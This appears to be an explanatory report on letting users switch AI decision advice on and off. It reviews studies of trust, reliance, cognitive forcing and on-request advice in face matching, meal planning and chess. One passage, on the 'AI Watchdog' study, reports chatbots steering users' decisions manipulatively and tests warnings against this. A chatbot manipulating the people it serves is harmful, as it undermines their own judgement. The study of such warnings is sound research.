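# Letting users switch AI advice on and off: effects on trust, reliance and the flow of work

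## What is optional AI advice, and what would make it a good design?

An AI advisory tool recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. Such tools help doctors read scans, lenders judge loan applications and border officers check passports. The advice is optional when the person can choose whether to see it, either by hiding it or by asking for it. This choice matters because a person who doesn't see the advice can't be misled by a wrong recommendation or helped by a correct one.

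### Four ways to show the same verdict

For example, a clerk might have to check whether the person at the counter is the person on the identity card. The screen shows two photographs, which software has already compared to reach a verdict of "match" or "mismatch". Always-shown advice appears beside every pair of faces, and the clerk cannot remove it. Hideable advice also appears beside every pair, but the clerk can click it away. On-request advice appears only when the clerk presses a key. With triggered advice, the clerk cannot choose whether to see the verdict. The clerk enters an answer, and the software shows its verdict only if a built-in rule applies, for instance that the two differ.

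Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested three of these designs on pairs of faces but left out the hideable one, which is a common omission. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted diagnosis, lists the three modes that clinical studies use most: the AI answers first, the AI follows up on the doctor's answer, or the doctor asks for help. None has a hide button. The names of the designs also vary between papers. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, a systematic review from 2025, sorted the interactions in 105 articles into seven patterns and criticized the field's lack of a common vocabulary for them. This report uses "always-shown" for what Kokje and colleagues call "concurrent" advice, and "on-request" for what they call "on-demand" advice.

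Hideable and on-request advice both let the clerk work with or without the verdict on screen, but they differ in what appears when the clerk does nothing, as a busy clerk often will. A clerk who hides a verdict has also usually read it first. Kokje and colleagues worry about the anchoring effect, in which an early piece of information pulls a later judgement towards itself. Clicking the verdict away does not undo that pull. Hiding therefore protects the clerk on the next pair of faces, provided that the setting carries over, while on-request advice already protects the clerk on the current pair. So a good result for on-request advice is weak evidence for a hide button.

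Whether the setting carries over depends on whether the switch applies to one case, one session (such as the clerk's shift) or the whole product. If it applies to one case, the clerk can use what he or she knows about that pair, such as that the card photograph is blurred and the software does badly with blurred photographs. If it applies to the whole shift, the clerk has to decide in the morning about faces that will turn up in the afternoon, so switching the advice off removes right and wrong verdicts in whatever proportion the software produces them.

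### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

People who build these tools often hope that giving users control will make them trust the tools. Trust here means an attitude towards the tool. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from older research on automation, in which a person trusts an agent when they expect it to help in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Participants in the study rated four statements about trust, including "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale.

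Reliance is what the person does with the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise distinguishes trust, the willingness to accept vulnerability, from reliance, which is acting on what the adviser recommends. People can trust an adviser without relying on the advice, or rely on the advice without trusting the adviser. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still finds the adviser's proposal the best one available. The clerk with a long queue may also follow a verdict without much believing it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also shape what people do.

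An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows that people's reliance on AI advice can change while their trust in it stays almost the same. Two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw which words had contributed to the AI's answer. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was correct, people who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer in 39% of cases, compared with 30% for those who didn't. Average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with explanations and 4.45 without, so the trust questionnaires alone would not have revealed the change in reliance.

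Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the right advice and rejecting the wrong. These terms describe behaviour, not its cause. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that overreliance may come from excessive trust, but also from user error or a wish to avoid responsibility for the outcome. A hide button might reduce anchoring, but it's hard to see how it would help with a clerk who follows the software to avoid blame.

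### Why agreement with the AI cannot measure appropriate reliance

The easiest measure of reliance to record is how often the final decision matches the AI's recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Eight reported this "agreement fraction", and eight reported a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's recommendation. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right, so neither can distinguish good reliance from bad.

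Schoeffer and colleagues use a small example to show that how often people follow AI advice doesn't determine how accurate their decisions are. An AI gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, of which seven are right and three wrong. A person follows seven and overrides three, so agreement is 70% whichever three they override. Their accuracy is 100% if all three overridden recommendations were wrong, 80% if two were, 60% if one was, and 40% if none were. Someone who picked the three overrides at random could expect 58%.

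The obvious fix is to count the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. This often changes how a result is interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants got one fused recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they got a separate one for each type of input. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against interpreting the overall gain as an improved ability to tell good advice from bad.

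Splitting the cases doesn't settle how to count people who agree with the AI by coincidence. Suppose the clerk would have said "match" anyway, the software says "match", and both are wrong. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers classify this case in incompatible ways. Ten of the 22 studies take what they call the traditional view and count it as overreliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and leave it out, since the advice changed nothing. The remaining two are based on whether the technology dominates the user, and classify the case as "detrimental reliance". Part of a reported fall in overreliance may therefore come from the paper's choice of definition.

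Schemmer and colleagues get round the coincidence problem by asking for an answer before the advice appears. The person decides, sees the advice and may then revise. Only disagreements count, and they yield two measures:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stood firm.

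Both run from 0 to 1, and both are needed, since a person who never changes an answer scores 1 on self-reliance and 0 on AI reliance. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no explanations switched to the AI's answer in 28% of cases when it was wrong and 30% when it was right. Schemmer and colleagues read the 72% resistance to wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it, but the similar switching rates look more like a general reluctance to change answers.

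The choice of denominator also affects measures of overreliance. One formula that Raees and Papangelis collected divides the number of right answers people abandoned for wrong advice by the number of all initial disagreements. Suppose a clerk with the right answer gives in to wrong advice half the time. If the software is wrong in 50 out of 100 disagreements, the clerk's overreliance is 25%. If better software is wrong in only 10 out of 100, it is 5%, though the clerk is just as easy to mislead. It is therefore a mistake to compare these figures between tools of different accuracy.

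When advice is always shown, there is no record of what the person would have thought alone, so some of the better measures of reliance can't be used. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an initial decision, but this changes the design, because it makes people think before they see the advice. When advice is shown only on request, an answer that matches the AI's is not a sign of reliance if the person never opened the advice. Kokje and colleagues therefore distinguish the "AI prediction", which exists for every pair of faces, from the "AI advice", which a participant saw.

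It also helps to ask which behaviour a switch is meant to change. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It compares real decision-makers with an ideally rational one facing the same task, and splits the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell cases apart. An off switch can easily change how often people follow the AI, but helping them judge when to follow it is much harder.

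### Seamlessness

A tool can improve decisions and still be a nuisance. A seamless tool adds few steps, delays or interruptions to the work it supports. In health care, which has a long history of decision support, people treat seamlessness as worth measuring in its own right. *Approaches to Measuring Patient-Centered CDS Workflow and Lifeflow Impact* (Desai, Osheroff and colleagues, 2023), a report for a US government agency, is entirely about how clinical decision support (CDS) affects the flow of work. Digital Health Canada's *clinical ai toolkit* lists time per task and the number of process steps removed among its measures for clinical AI.

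Four quantities cover most of what matters for optional advice: time per case, steps per case (the clicks and keypresses the interface requires), how often the tool interrupts people unasked, and the share of cases in which people use it. Interruptions are mainly a risk with triggered advice. For on-request advice, the share of cases in which people use the tool is the request rate.

A design can do well on one of these measures and worse on another. A clerk who checks 400 faces in a shift and opens the verdict for a quarter of them makes 100 extra keypresses but has 300 fewer verdicts to read and weigh. Whether this saves time overall has to be measured. A low request rate may mean that the clerk asks only in doubtful cases, or that the clerk has forgotten the button exists.

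Seamlessness and appropriate reliance are in some tension. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which people decided faster and felt more confident when the AI answered first, whereas making people decide first reduced overreliance on wrong recommendations. It classes on-request advice as a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step meant to make people think about a case before they accept advice. A designer who removes that step to make the interface smoother may also lose its benefit.

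Even a full set of these measures can miss things. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of clinical AI focus too narrowly on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the task the AI was trained for, and so overlook other ways a tool may be valuable to clinicians. Still, most arguments for optional advice begin with accuracy, where simple arithmetic is very useful.

### The break-even arithmetic

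Compare optional advice with always-shown advice on the same cases. Let p be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its recommendation is right. Where the AI is wrong, hiding its advice should help, because fewer people get misled. Let G be that gain in human accuracy. Where the AI is right, hiding its advice should hurt, because people lose a correct hint. Let L be that loss. The wrong cases make up a share 1 − p of the total and the right cases a share p, so overall accuracy changes by

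(1 − p)G − pL

and optional advice wins when (1 − p)G is greater than pL. The bookkeeping is the same as in Schoeffer and colleagues' framework, where final accuracy is the share of cases in which people follow right advice plus the share in which they override wrong advice.

If optional advice brought a respectable gain of 10 percentage points on the cases where the AI is wrong, how large a loss could that offset on the cases where it is right?

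| AI accuracy | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 cases | Errors that the 10-point gain avoids | Largest loss it offsets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 75% | 250 | 25 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 92.5% | 75 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the AI is 75% accurate, optional advice still reduces total errors when people do 3 percentage points worse on the cases where the AI was right. If it is 92.5% accurate, like the software that Kokje and colleagues used, a loss of one point on those cases is already too much, because it would add about nine errors per 1,000 cases while avoiding only seven or eight.

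Suppose the switch makes people follow the AI less, with no better sense of when to do so. In a yes-or-no task G then equals L, because every extra override either corrects a wrong recommendation or spoils a right one, and people override both kinds more often by the same amount. Making advice optional then lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Each 10-point drop in following the AI lowers accuracy by 5 points when the AI is right 75% of the time, and by 8.5 points when it is right 92.5% of the time. A switch can therefore reduce overreliance and still make decisions less accurate.

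Two things can soften the verdict. First, some errors may do more harm than others. If a mistake caused by following the software is c times as harmful as one the clerk makes without its help, the gain is multiplied by c. With G equal to L, c would have to exceed 3 at 75% accuracy and about 12 at 92.5%. That is plausible in some jobs, but someone has to make the case for each one. Second, p is an average. If the software is right on only 60% of blurred photographs, the first row of the table applies to those photographs, whatever the overall accuracy. This is the best argument for a switch that works case by case, but it depends on the clerk knowing where the software is weak.

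Optional advice can also beat always-shown advice and still do worse than the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues show that in yes-or-no tasks, a person can't improve on an AI with accuracy p unless they follow it in more than 2p − 1 of cases. This threshold is 40% of cases for an AI with 70% accuracy and 80% for one with 90%.

G is also hard to measure in experiments, and it gets harder as the AI's accuracy rises. The face-matching participants judged pairs in blocks of 40, and at 92.5% accuracy the AI gave three wrong verdicts per block. Hiding advice could help only on those three pairs, but it could do harm on any of the other 37.

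The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for hiding its advice to improve users' overall accuracy. Kokje and colleagues note that some face-recognition systems now come close to perfect accuracy under ideal conditions. If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a 10-point gain in users' accuracy when it is wrong would offset a loss of only one hundredth of a point when it is right. A designer would then need a reason other than reducing mistakes to include a hide button.

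## Does advice on request reduce overreliance?

Two sets of experiments have tested whether on-request advice helps people reject wrong recommendations. In the better-known set, overreliance fell sharply, but the researchers combined the results for an advice button with those for two other designs. The second set tested on-request advice alone and found no overall benefit.

### Why a delay might help

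People often follow wrong advice on cases they would otherwise have got right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

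The usual explanation is anchoring, in which whatever a person sees first pulls their judgment toward it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this effect in pathology experts, who made numerical estimates from tissue images with and without seeing an AI's estimate. For a given unaided estimate, every 10-point increase in the AI's estimate raised the expert's final answer by about 4.4 points. The effect appeared whether the AI's estimate would have improved or worsened the expert's answer, and it grew under time pressure.

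A sensible person gives some weight to a good adviser, so moving towards advice isn't a mistake in itself. Experiments that change only the order in which people see things provide better evidence of anchoring. In *First Impressions* (2026), people agreed more with AI summaries of user reviews when they read the summary before the reviews. When they read it afterwards, it often didn't change their opinion. Early advice may also change how much evidence people want before they decide. In an experiment with 290 people, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a design built around recommendations with one built around hypotheses. Performance was the same, but people who got recommendations settled for less evidence.

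On-request advice is meant to give people time to form their own view before the AI's advice can anchor them. That makes it a form of cognitive forcing, a technique used in medicine before AI researchers adopted it. Checklists, diagnostic time-outs and the habit of explicitly ruling out an alternative all interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision. The theory is that people make most decisions with fast mental shortcuts and rarely switch to slow analysis, because it takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) apply this to AI in *To Trust or to Think*, arguing that people seldom examine each recommendation and instead develop a general rule about when to follow the software.

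Unsolicited advice that contradicts someone's first idea may provoke reactance, meaning that the person resists the advice. People might resist less if they had asked for the advice. But they would then be more willing to accept wrong advice as well as right advice, which would work against the hoped-for reduction in overreliance.

A button is also a weak way to make people think, because they can press it as soon as the case appears. Advice on request then differs from always-shown advice only by an extra click. Buçinca and colleagues call it a "light form" of cognitive forcing.

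### Choosing ingredients with a fallible AI

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten, so a random guess would find the ingredient to remove about 10% of the time. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to recognise the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which was a low-carbohydrate food.

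Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the advice immediately, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One version of this ordinary explained advice also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same advice and explanation in different ways:

- On request: participants could click a button labelled "See AI's suggestion", and otherwise worked alone.
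- Update: participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Wait: participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds, and then the advice.

Each participant used two of the designs, for 12 scored questions each, and the AI was wrong on three of every 12.

| Outcome | No AI | Ordinary explained advice | Three forcing designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
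| Found the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best complete swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers and cut overreliance by 16 percentage points. But people with no AI did far better on those meals, so forcing removed only part of the harm. For the complete swap, which also required the best replacement, overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over all questions, people were about equally accurate with forcing and with ordinary advice, and in both cases less accurate than the AI would have been alone.

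The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time with ordinary advice and 67% with forcing. So forcing gained about 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 on the rest, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Forcing is still better than hiding advice at random. To get the same 19-point gain, a designer would have to hide the advice on nearly half the questions. That would lower accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right, because people without AI found the right ingredient in only about 40% of those cases. Participants with forcing therefore seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad, not just less inclined to follow it.

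### What the meal experiment can't tell us about the button

These figures combine three quite different designs. Everyone in the update and wait designs eventually saw the advice, but people with the button might never open it. Unlike the button, the update design also made people commit to an answer first. The fall from 64% to 48% could therefore have come mostly from either the update or the wait design.

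Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, but their experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, such as one between the button and the update design. The analysis covers 663 answers to questions where the AI was wrong, spread over five designs with AI. That is about 130 answers per design, from people who each gave only three. The listed measures don't include how often people clicked the button, so a reader can't tell whether it worked by making people think or by keeping the advice hidden.

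Later studies give more reason to doubt that every forcing design works. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulative chatbots on 150 people. Without warnings, participants followed the chatbot's steering in 71.7% of decisions. A warning they could dismiss cut this to 53.7%. When they had to write a reply to the same warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the others. With 30 people per group, the study can't rule out a modest benefit from requiring a reply, but it found no sign of one. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions.

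### Who benefited, and what they thought of it

To see who gained from forcing, Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best complete swaps from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The high group already did better on the task as a whole, and the researchers worry that forcing could widen the gap.

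The evidence for such a gap is weaker than it appears. On the easier step of finding the ingredient to remove, both groups improved significantly, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other also doesn't show that the groups differ. The high group also had more room to reduce its overreliance, because with ordinary advice it chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the low group, which made more mistakes of its own.

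When users have to request advice, need for cognition can matter simply because it affects how often they ask. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 142 people chose exercise plans for fictional clients, sometimes with on-request advice. People low in need for cognition opened the advice 21% of the time, and people high in it 52%. The first group therefore often decided without advice, which protects them when the AI is wrong but has little to do with careful thought.

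The same paper casts some doubt on the theory behind forcing, which is that people overrely because they don't think about the advice. If so, those who overrely more should also learn less about the task. In the first evaluation experiment, with 316 people, there was practically no correlation between overreliance and learning. In the second, people low in need for cognition who saw only explanations, with no recommendation, learned more than those who saw both, but also overrelied more. Some people may think about a misleading explanation and find it convincing, in which case a delay won't help them much.

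In the meal experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust was lower with forcing (3.72 against 3.91), as was willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants high in need for cognition, the group in which forcing reduced overreliance most clearly, trusted the AI significantly less with forcing (3.56 against 3.89), while trust in the low group was 3.93 either way. Like the accuracy results, these ratings pool the button with the two stricter designs, and people may well mind a button less than a 30-second wait.

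### On-request advice by itself

Kokje and colleagues isolated the effect of giving advice on request. In their Experiment 1a, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces. Advice was always shown for half the pairs and available on request for the other half. Which pairs were in each half varied across participants, so neither condition had the easier faces. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that it was right 92.5% of the time, and they got no feedback.

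Participants opened the verdict on 26.5% of on-request trials. Overall accuracy was about the same as with always-shown advice (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.05). The odds are the number of right decisions for every wrong one, so a ratio below 1 means that people did worse with on-request advice. For a typical participant and pair of faces, the interval runs from a loss of about 1.1 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of about 0.2, so any overall benefit on this task is probably small.

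The overall figure combines effects in opposite directions. The table below shows the odds ratios for a right decision, relative to always-shown advice. The ratios for wrong verdicts are the paper's main odds ratios multiplied by its interaction terms.

| On-request trials | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Verdict not opened | 0.72 | 1.95 |
| Verdict opened | 1.50 | 0.74 |

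When the AI was right, on-request advice made people perform slightly but significantly worse (0.87, interval 0.76 to 1.00, p = 0.049). When the AI was wrong, they did somewhat better, but not significantly. With only six wrong verdicts per participant in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. The evidence that the two effects differ is stronger (interaction 1.61, interval 1.10 to 2.36), as one would expect if on-request advice weakens the influence of both right and wrong verdicts.

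When the AI was right, the statistical model's estimate of a typical participant's accuracy on a typical pair was about 95.6% with always-shown advice and 94.9% with on-request advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 70% and 77%. By the break-even arithmetic, a gain of 6.5 points on wrong verdicts from an AI this accurate can offset a loss of only about half a point on right ones. The estimated loss was 0.6 points, so even if the gain is real, it was too small to raise overall accuracy.

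If the forcing designs from the meal experiment produced the same 19-point gain and 5-point loss here, with an AI that is right 92.5% of the time, overall accuracy would fall by about 3 points. Much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments may therefore come from the difference in the AI's accuracy. The meal advice also listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could compare the list with the photograph and notice what was missing, whereas the face-matching advice was a single word. Forcing people to think about advice should help more when the advice contains something to check.

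### Similarity scores on request

In Experiment 1b, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could request a similarity score for the two faces. A score above 60% meant the software classed the pair as a match. Because nobody could avoid the advice itself, the experiment tested only optional supporting information. Kokje and colleagues again found no significant overall effect of making the score optional rather than always showing it, whether the AI was right or wrong.

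Participants requested the score on 12.6% of trials, more often when the AI's verdict was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). Compared with trials where the score was always on screen, the odds of a correct decision were lower when participants requested it (odds ratio 0.73, interval 0.56 to 0.95) and about the same when they didn't (1.06, interval 0.93 to 1.21). The drop came mainly from cases where the AI was right, with an odds ratio of 0.70 after a request.

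In Experiment 1a, people agreed with the advice more often when they had asked for it than when it was always on screen. In Experiment 1b, they agreed with the advice less often after asking for the score. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for advice when they can't decide, and for a score when they already doubt the advice. This is plausible, but nobody asked the participants why they pressed the key.

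They contrast this with an experiment by Papenkordt on classifying objects, where people who requested explanations relied on the AI more, which reduced underreliance but not overreliance. An explanation in words may reassure a doubter when a bare number wouldn't, but the tasks also differed, so it is hard to tell whether this explains the different results.

### Why opened and unopened cases aren't comparable

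In Experiment 1a, the odds of a right decision were 50% higher when participants opened a right verdict than when they left it closed, and nearly twice as high when they left a wrong verdict closed as when they opened it. These differences may not be effects of opening the verdict, because participants chose which verdicts to open, and whatever made them open one could also have affected their answer.

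Suppose a clerk gets 98% of clear photographs right and 70% of blurred ones, opens the AI's verdict only for the blurred ones, and never changes an answer because of it. Accuracy will be 28 points lower on the opened cases, even though the advice had no effect. This selection problem could account for much of people's good performance when the verdict was wrong and they left it closed. They probably left it closed on faces they found easy, and would often have rejected a wrong verdict on those faces anyway.

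The same problem affects the finding that people follow advice more when they ask for it. Someone with no idea of the answer is likely to accept a verdict whether or not they asked for it. People who open many verdicts may also be more deferential in general. Kokje and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and between pairs of faces, which accounts for pairs that are hard for everyone but not for a pair that puzzled one participant on one trial. Similarly, the low accuracy after requests for the similarity score in Experiment 1b doesn't show that the score did harm, because people may have asked for it on pairs they would have got wrong anyway.

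The sound comparison is between all on-request trials and all always-shown trials, whether or not anyone opened the verdict. It avoids the selection problem because the experimenters chose the design for each pair. Its odds ratio is 0.93.

An experimenter could test the effect of requested advice by randomly choosing which requests to grant. Some requests would bring up the advice and others a message that none was available, so people who were equally keen to see it would differ only in whether they did. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used a related idea, with an AI that withheld its recommendation on two of eight tasks. The researchers deliberately didn't tie this to the tasks' difficulty or the AI's uncertainty. If they had, people might have responded to that rule instead of to the general experience of getting advice only some of the time.

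### Nobody seems to have tested a hide button

No published experiment appears to have compared advice that is always shown with advice that is shown by default but can be hidden. The evidence above concerns advice shown only on request. In Experiment 1a, participants left the verdict unopened on almost three-quarters of trials. If people press a hide button as rarely as those participants opened the verdict, they will see far more advice than they would on request, including more wrong advice.

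Some evidence also suggests that people can't easily disregard a verdict once they have read it. In a face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann, cited by Kokje and colleagues, people took the AI's judgements into account even after being told to ignore them.

A proper test would randomly assign people to advice that is always shown, advice they can hide, or advice they must request. It would need to record performance on the case where someone pressed "hide" separately from performance on later cases. It would also need to compare entire groups, including people who never used the button.

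## Do people open the advice when they need it?

On-request advice works well only if people open it mainly in the cases they would otherwise get wrong. To do that, they need metacognition, the ability to judge their own thinking. A clerk who misjudges whether two faces match but feels sure has no reason to open the advice.

### Trust against self-confidence

In the classic account of this choice, which comes from research on industrial automation, people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. In four experiments reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurization plant that sometimes developed faults. They could leave each of three controllers on automatic or take over by hand, and they rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual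 control. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published the account in a 1994 paper with the same title.

In simplified form, a person uses the automation when

T − S + b > 0

where T is trust, S is self-confidence on the same scale, and b is that person's general leaning towards or away from automation. Lee used a fuller time-series model, which follows how trust and self-confidence change from one trial to the next. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Part of that good fit comes from giving each person their own b, though b does seem to measure something real, since it matched people's general attitudes towards automation.

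The rule describes what people do, which may be far from what they should do, because it doesn't depend on whether the person is about to make a mistake. Lee and Moray (1992) report in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* that when disturbances made the plant hard to run by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control, and some kept manual control until the plant failed catastrophically. Operators did switch to manual when the automatic controllers failed. They noticed, or at least acted on, the machine's failures more readily than their own.

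Later studies also suggest that people who do badly without help aren't much more likely to ask for it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviews the small literature on automation that people can switch on and off. In one study by Riley, people's accuracy without automation did not correlate with how often they used it. In another by de Vries and colleagues, people who planned routes badly by hand used the automated planner no more than those who planned well.

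Patton then tested about 150 students on a warehouse task. They had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of its filling up, while also matching package codes. An alert that was right about 86% of the time could tell them when a truck was full. After trying the task with and without the alert, they chose whether to have it on for the next block. Harder package codes cut correct truck dispatches from 63% to 57%. However, students' confidence in dispatching trucks by hand barely changed (6.55 to 6.33 out of 10), and the share who turned on the alert didn't change significantly. Students who never turned it on reported far more confidence in themselves than trust in the alert, as the classic account predicts. But they gave these ratings after making their choice, so working by hand may have raised their confidence.

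Two of Patton's other results are more encouraging. When participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, their use of automation did differ between the easiest and the hardest level, so people may respond to difficulty once it is obvious enough. In the warehouse task, students who had first worked by hand chose the alert more often than those who had started with it. Letting people try a task by hand before offering them help may be an easy way to improve their judgement of when to use it.

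### What overconfidence costs

The clerk in the earlier example gets 98% of clear pairs and 70% of blurred pairs right without help. The clerk now checks 600 clear pairs and 400 blurred ones. The software gets 90% of both kinds right, and the clerk knows this. The clerk opens the software's verdict whenever they expect to do worse than the software, and follows every verdict they open. The number of errors then depends only on the clerk's beliefs about their own accuracy.

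| Clerk's belief about their own accuracy | Verdicts opened | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on every pair | None | 132 |
| 87% on every pair | All 1,000 | 100 |
| 98% on clear pairs, 70% on blurred pairs | The 400 blurred pairs | 52 |

The overconfident clerk never opens the advice and makes 120 errors on the blurred pairs, where the software would have made 40. On-request advice is worse for this clerk than always-shown advice, with which the clerk would make 100 errors by following it every time.

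The clerk who believes they are 87% accurate is right on average but can't tell the doubtful pairs from the easy ones. This clerk therefore opens the advice for every pair, and the button brings no benefit. Telling staff their average score would solve only part of the problem, because most of the possible gain comes from knowing which pairs are doubtful.

### Confidence in oneself and in generative AI

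The same two kinds of confidence predict when people ask a chatbot for help. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before planning each event, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. They could then write the plan alone or click to see one the researchers had generated earlier with GPT-4.

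Raising someone's confidence in the AI by one standard deviation multiplied the odds that they asked for its advice by about five, and raising their self-confidence by the same amount cut those odds to about a fifth. This is close to what we would expect if people simply compared their confidence in the AI with their confidence in themselves.

Participants asked for advice on 81% of events, compared with about a quarter of pairs in the face-matching experiment. Many may have asked to save work rather than because they felt more doubtful, since writing a plan takes effort and a click produces one immediately. More than half of the plans they submitted after asking were very similar to the AI's.

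It's hard to say whether people were right to decline the advice. Their plans covered 27% of the steps in an ideal plan, compared with 55% for people who asked for it. But this measure favours long plans, and the AI's plan was long. The researchers had also removed one important step from each AI plan without telling participants. That step appeared in 30% of the plans written without advice and only 15% of those written with it, so people who asked seem to have checked less for missing steps.

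Self-confidence was a poor guide to the quality of the plans. Among people who declined the advice, plans were 2.1 percentage points more complete for each standard deviation of self-confidence, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.8 to 6.0, so there may have been no relationship. Colombatto and colleagues nonetheless suggest that these people had some insight into how complete their plans were. Among people who asked for advice, the more self-confident wrote slightly less complete plans.

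Asking for advice, or declining it, may also make people more likely to do the same again. In the first study, people who declined advice tended to become more confident in themselves, while people who asked became more confident in the AI, although nobody had told either group how good their plans were. An overconfident person could therefore become even less likely to ask. But in the second study, in which the researchers assigned advice to 300 people at random, seeing the advice raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. So the extra self-confidence of those who declined in the first study may have more to do with who they were than with the effect of declining.

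### Chess players look at their wins

In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied requests for AI feedback on the free chess website Lichess. After a game, players can ask Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, to rate every move and point out better ones. Unlike advice, this feedback comes too late to change the result, but players face a similar choice about when to ask for it.

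The data cover 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against bots over more than five years. Lichess records whether anyone has analysed a game but not who did, though in games against bots the human player almost certainly did. Players requested feedback on 15% of games, and 71% of players never requested it in their first 50 games.

Players requested feedback on 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses. People generally avoid news of their own failures, and may avoid it even more when they have to request it. One standard deviation more skill raised the odds of requesting feedback on a loss by about 23%, so weaker players, who had the most to correct, were less likely to seek feedback on their losses.

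It is less clear whether this harmed the players. In an earlier version of the work, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert concluded that feedback on failures improved later play and feedback on successes made it worse. The raw figures in the revised paper still show this pattern, but the differences are tiny. Each loss a player had analysed was associated with a gain of about 0.05 points on a 100-point scale of move accuracy, and each win with a similar drop. Both effects fell to zero once the researchers corrected for the fact that players choose when to ask for feedback. They attribute the original pattern to motivated players, who study their losses and would have improved anyway.

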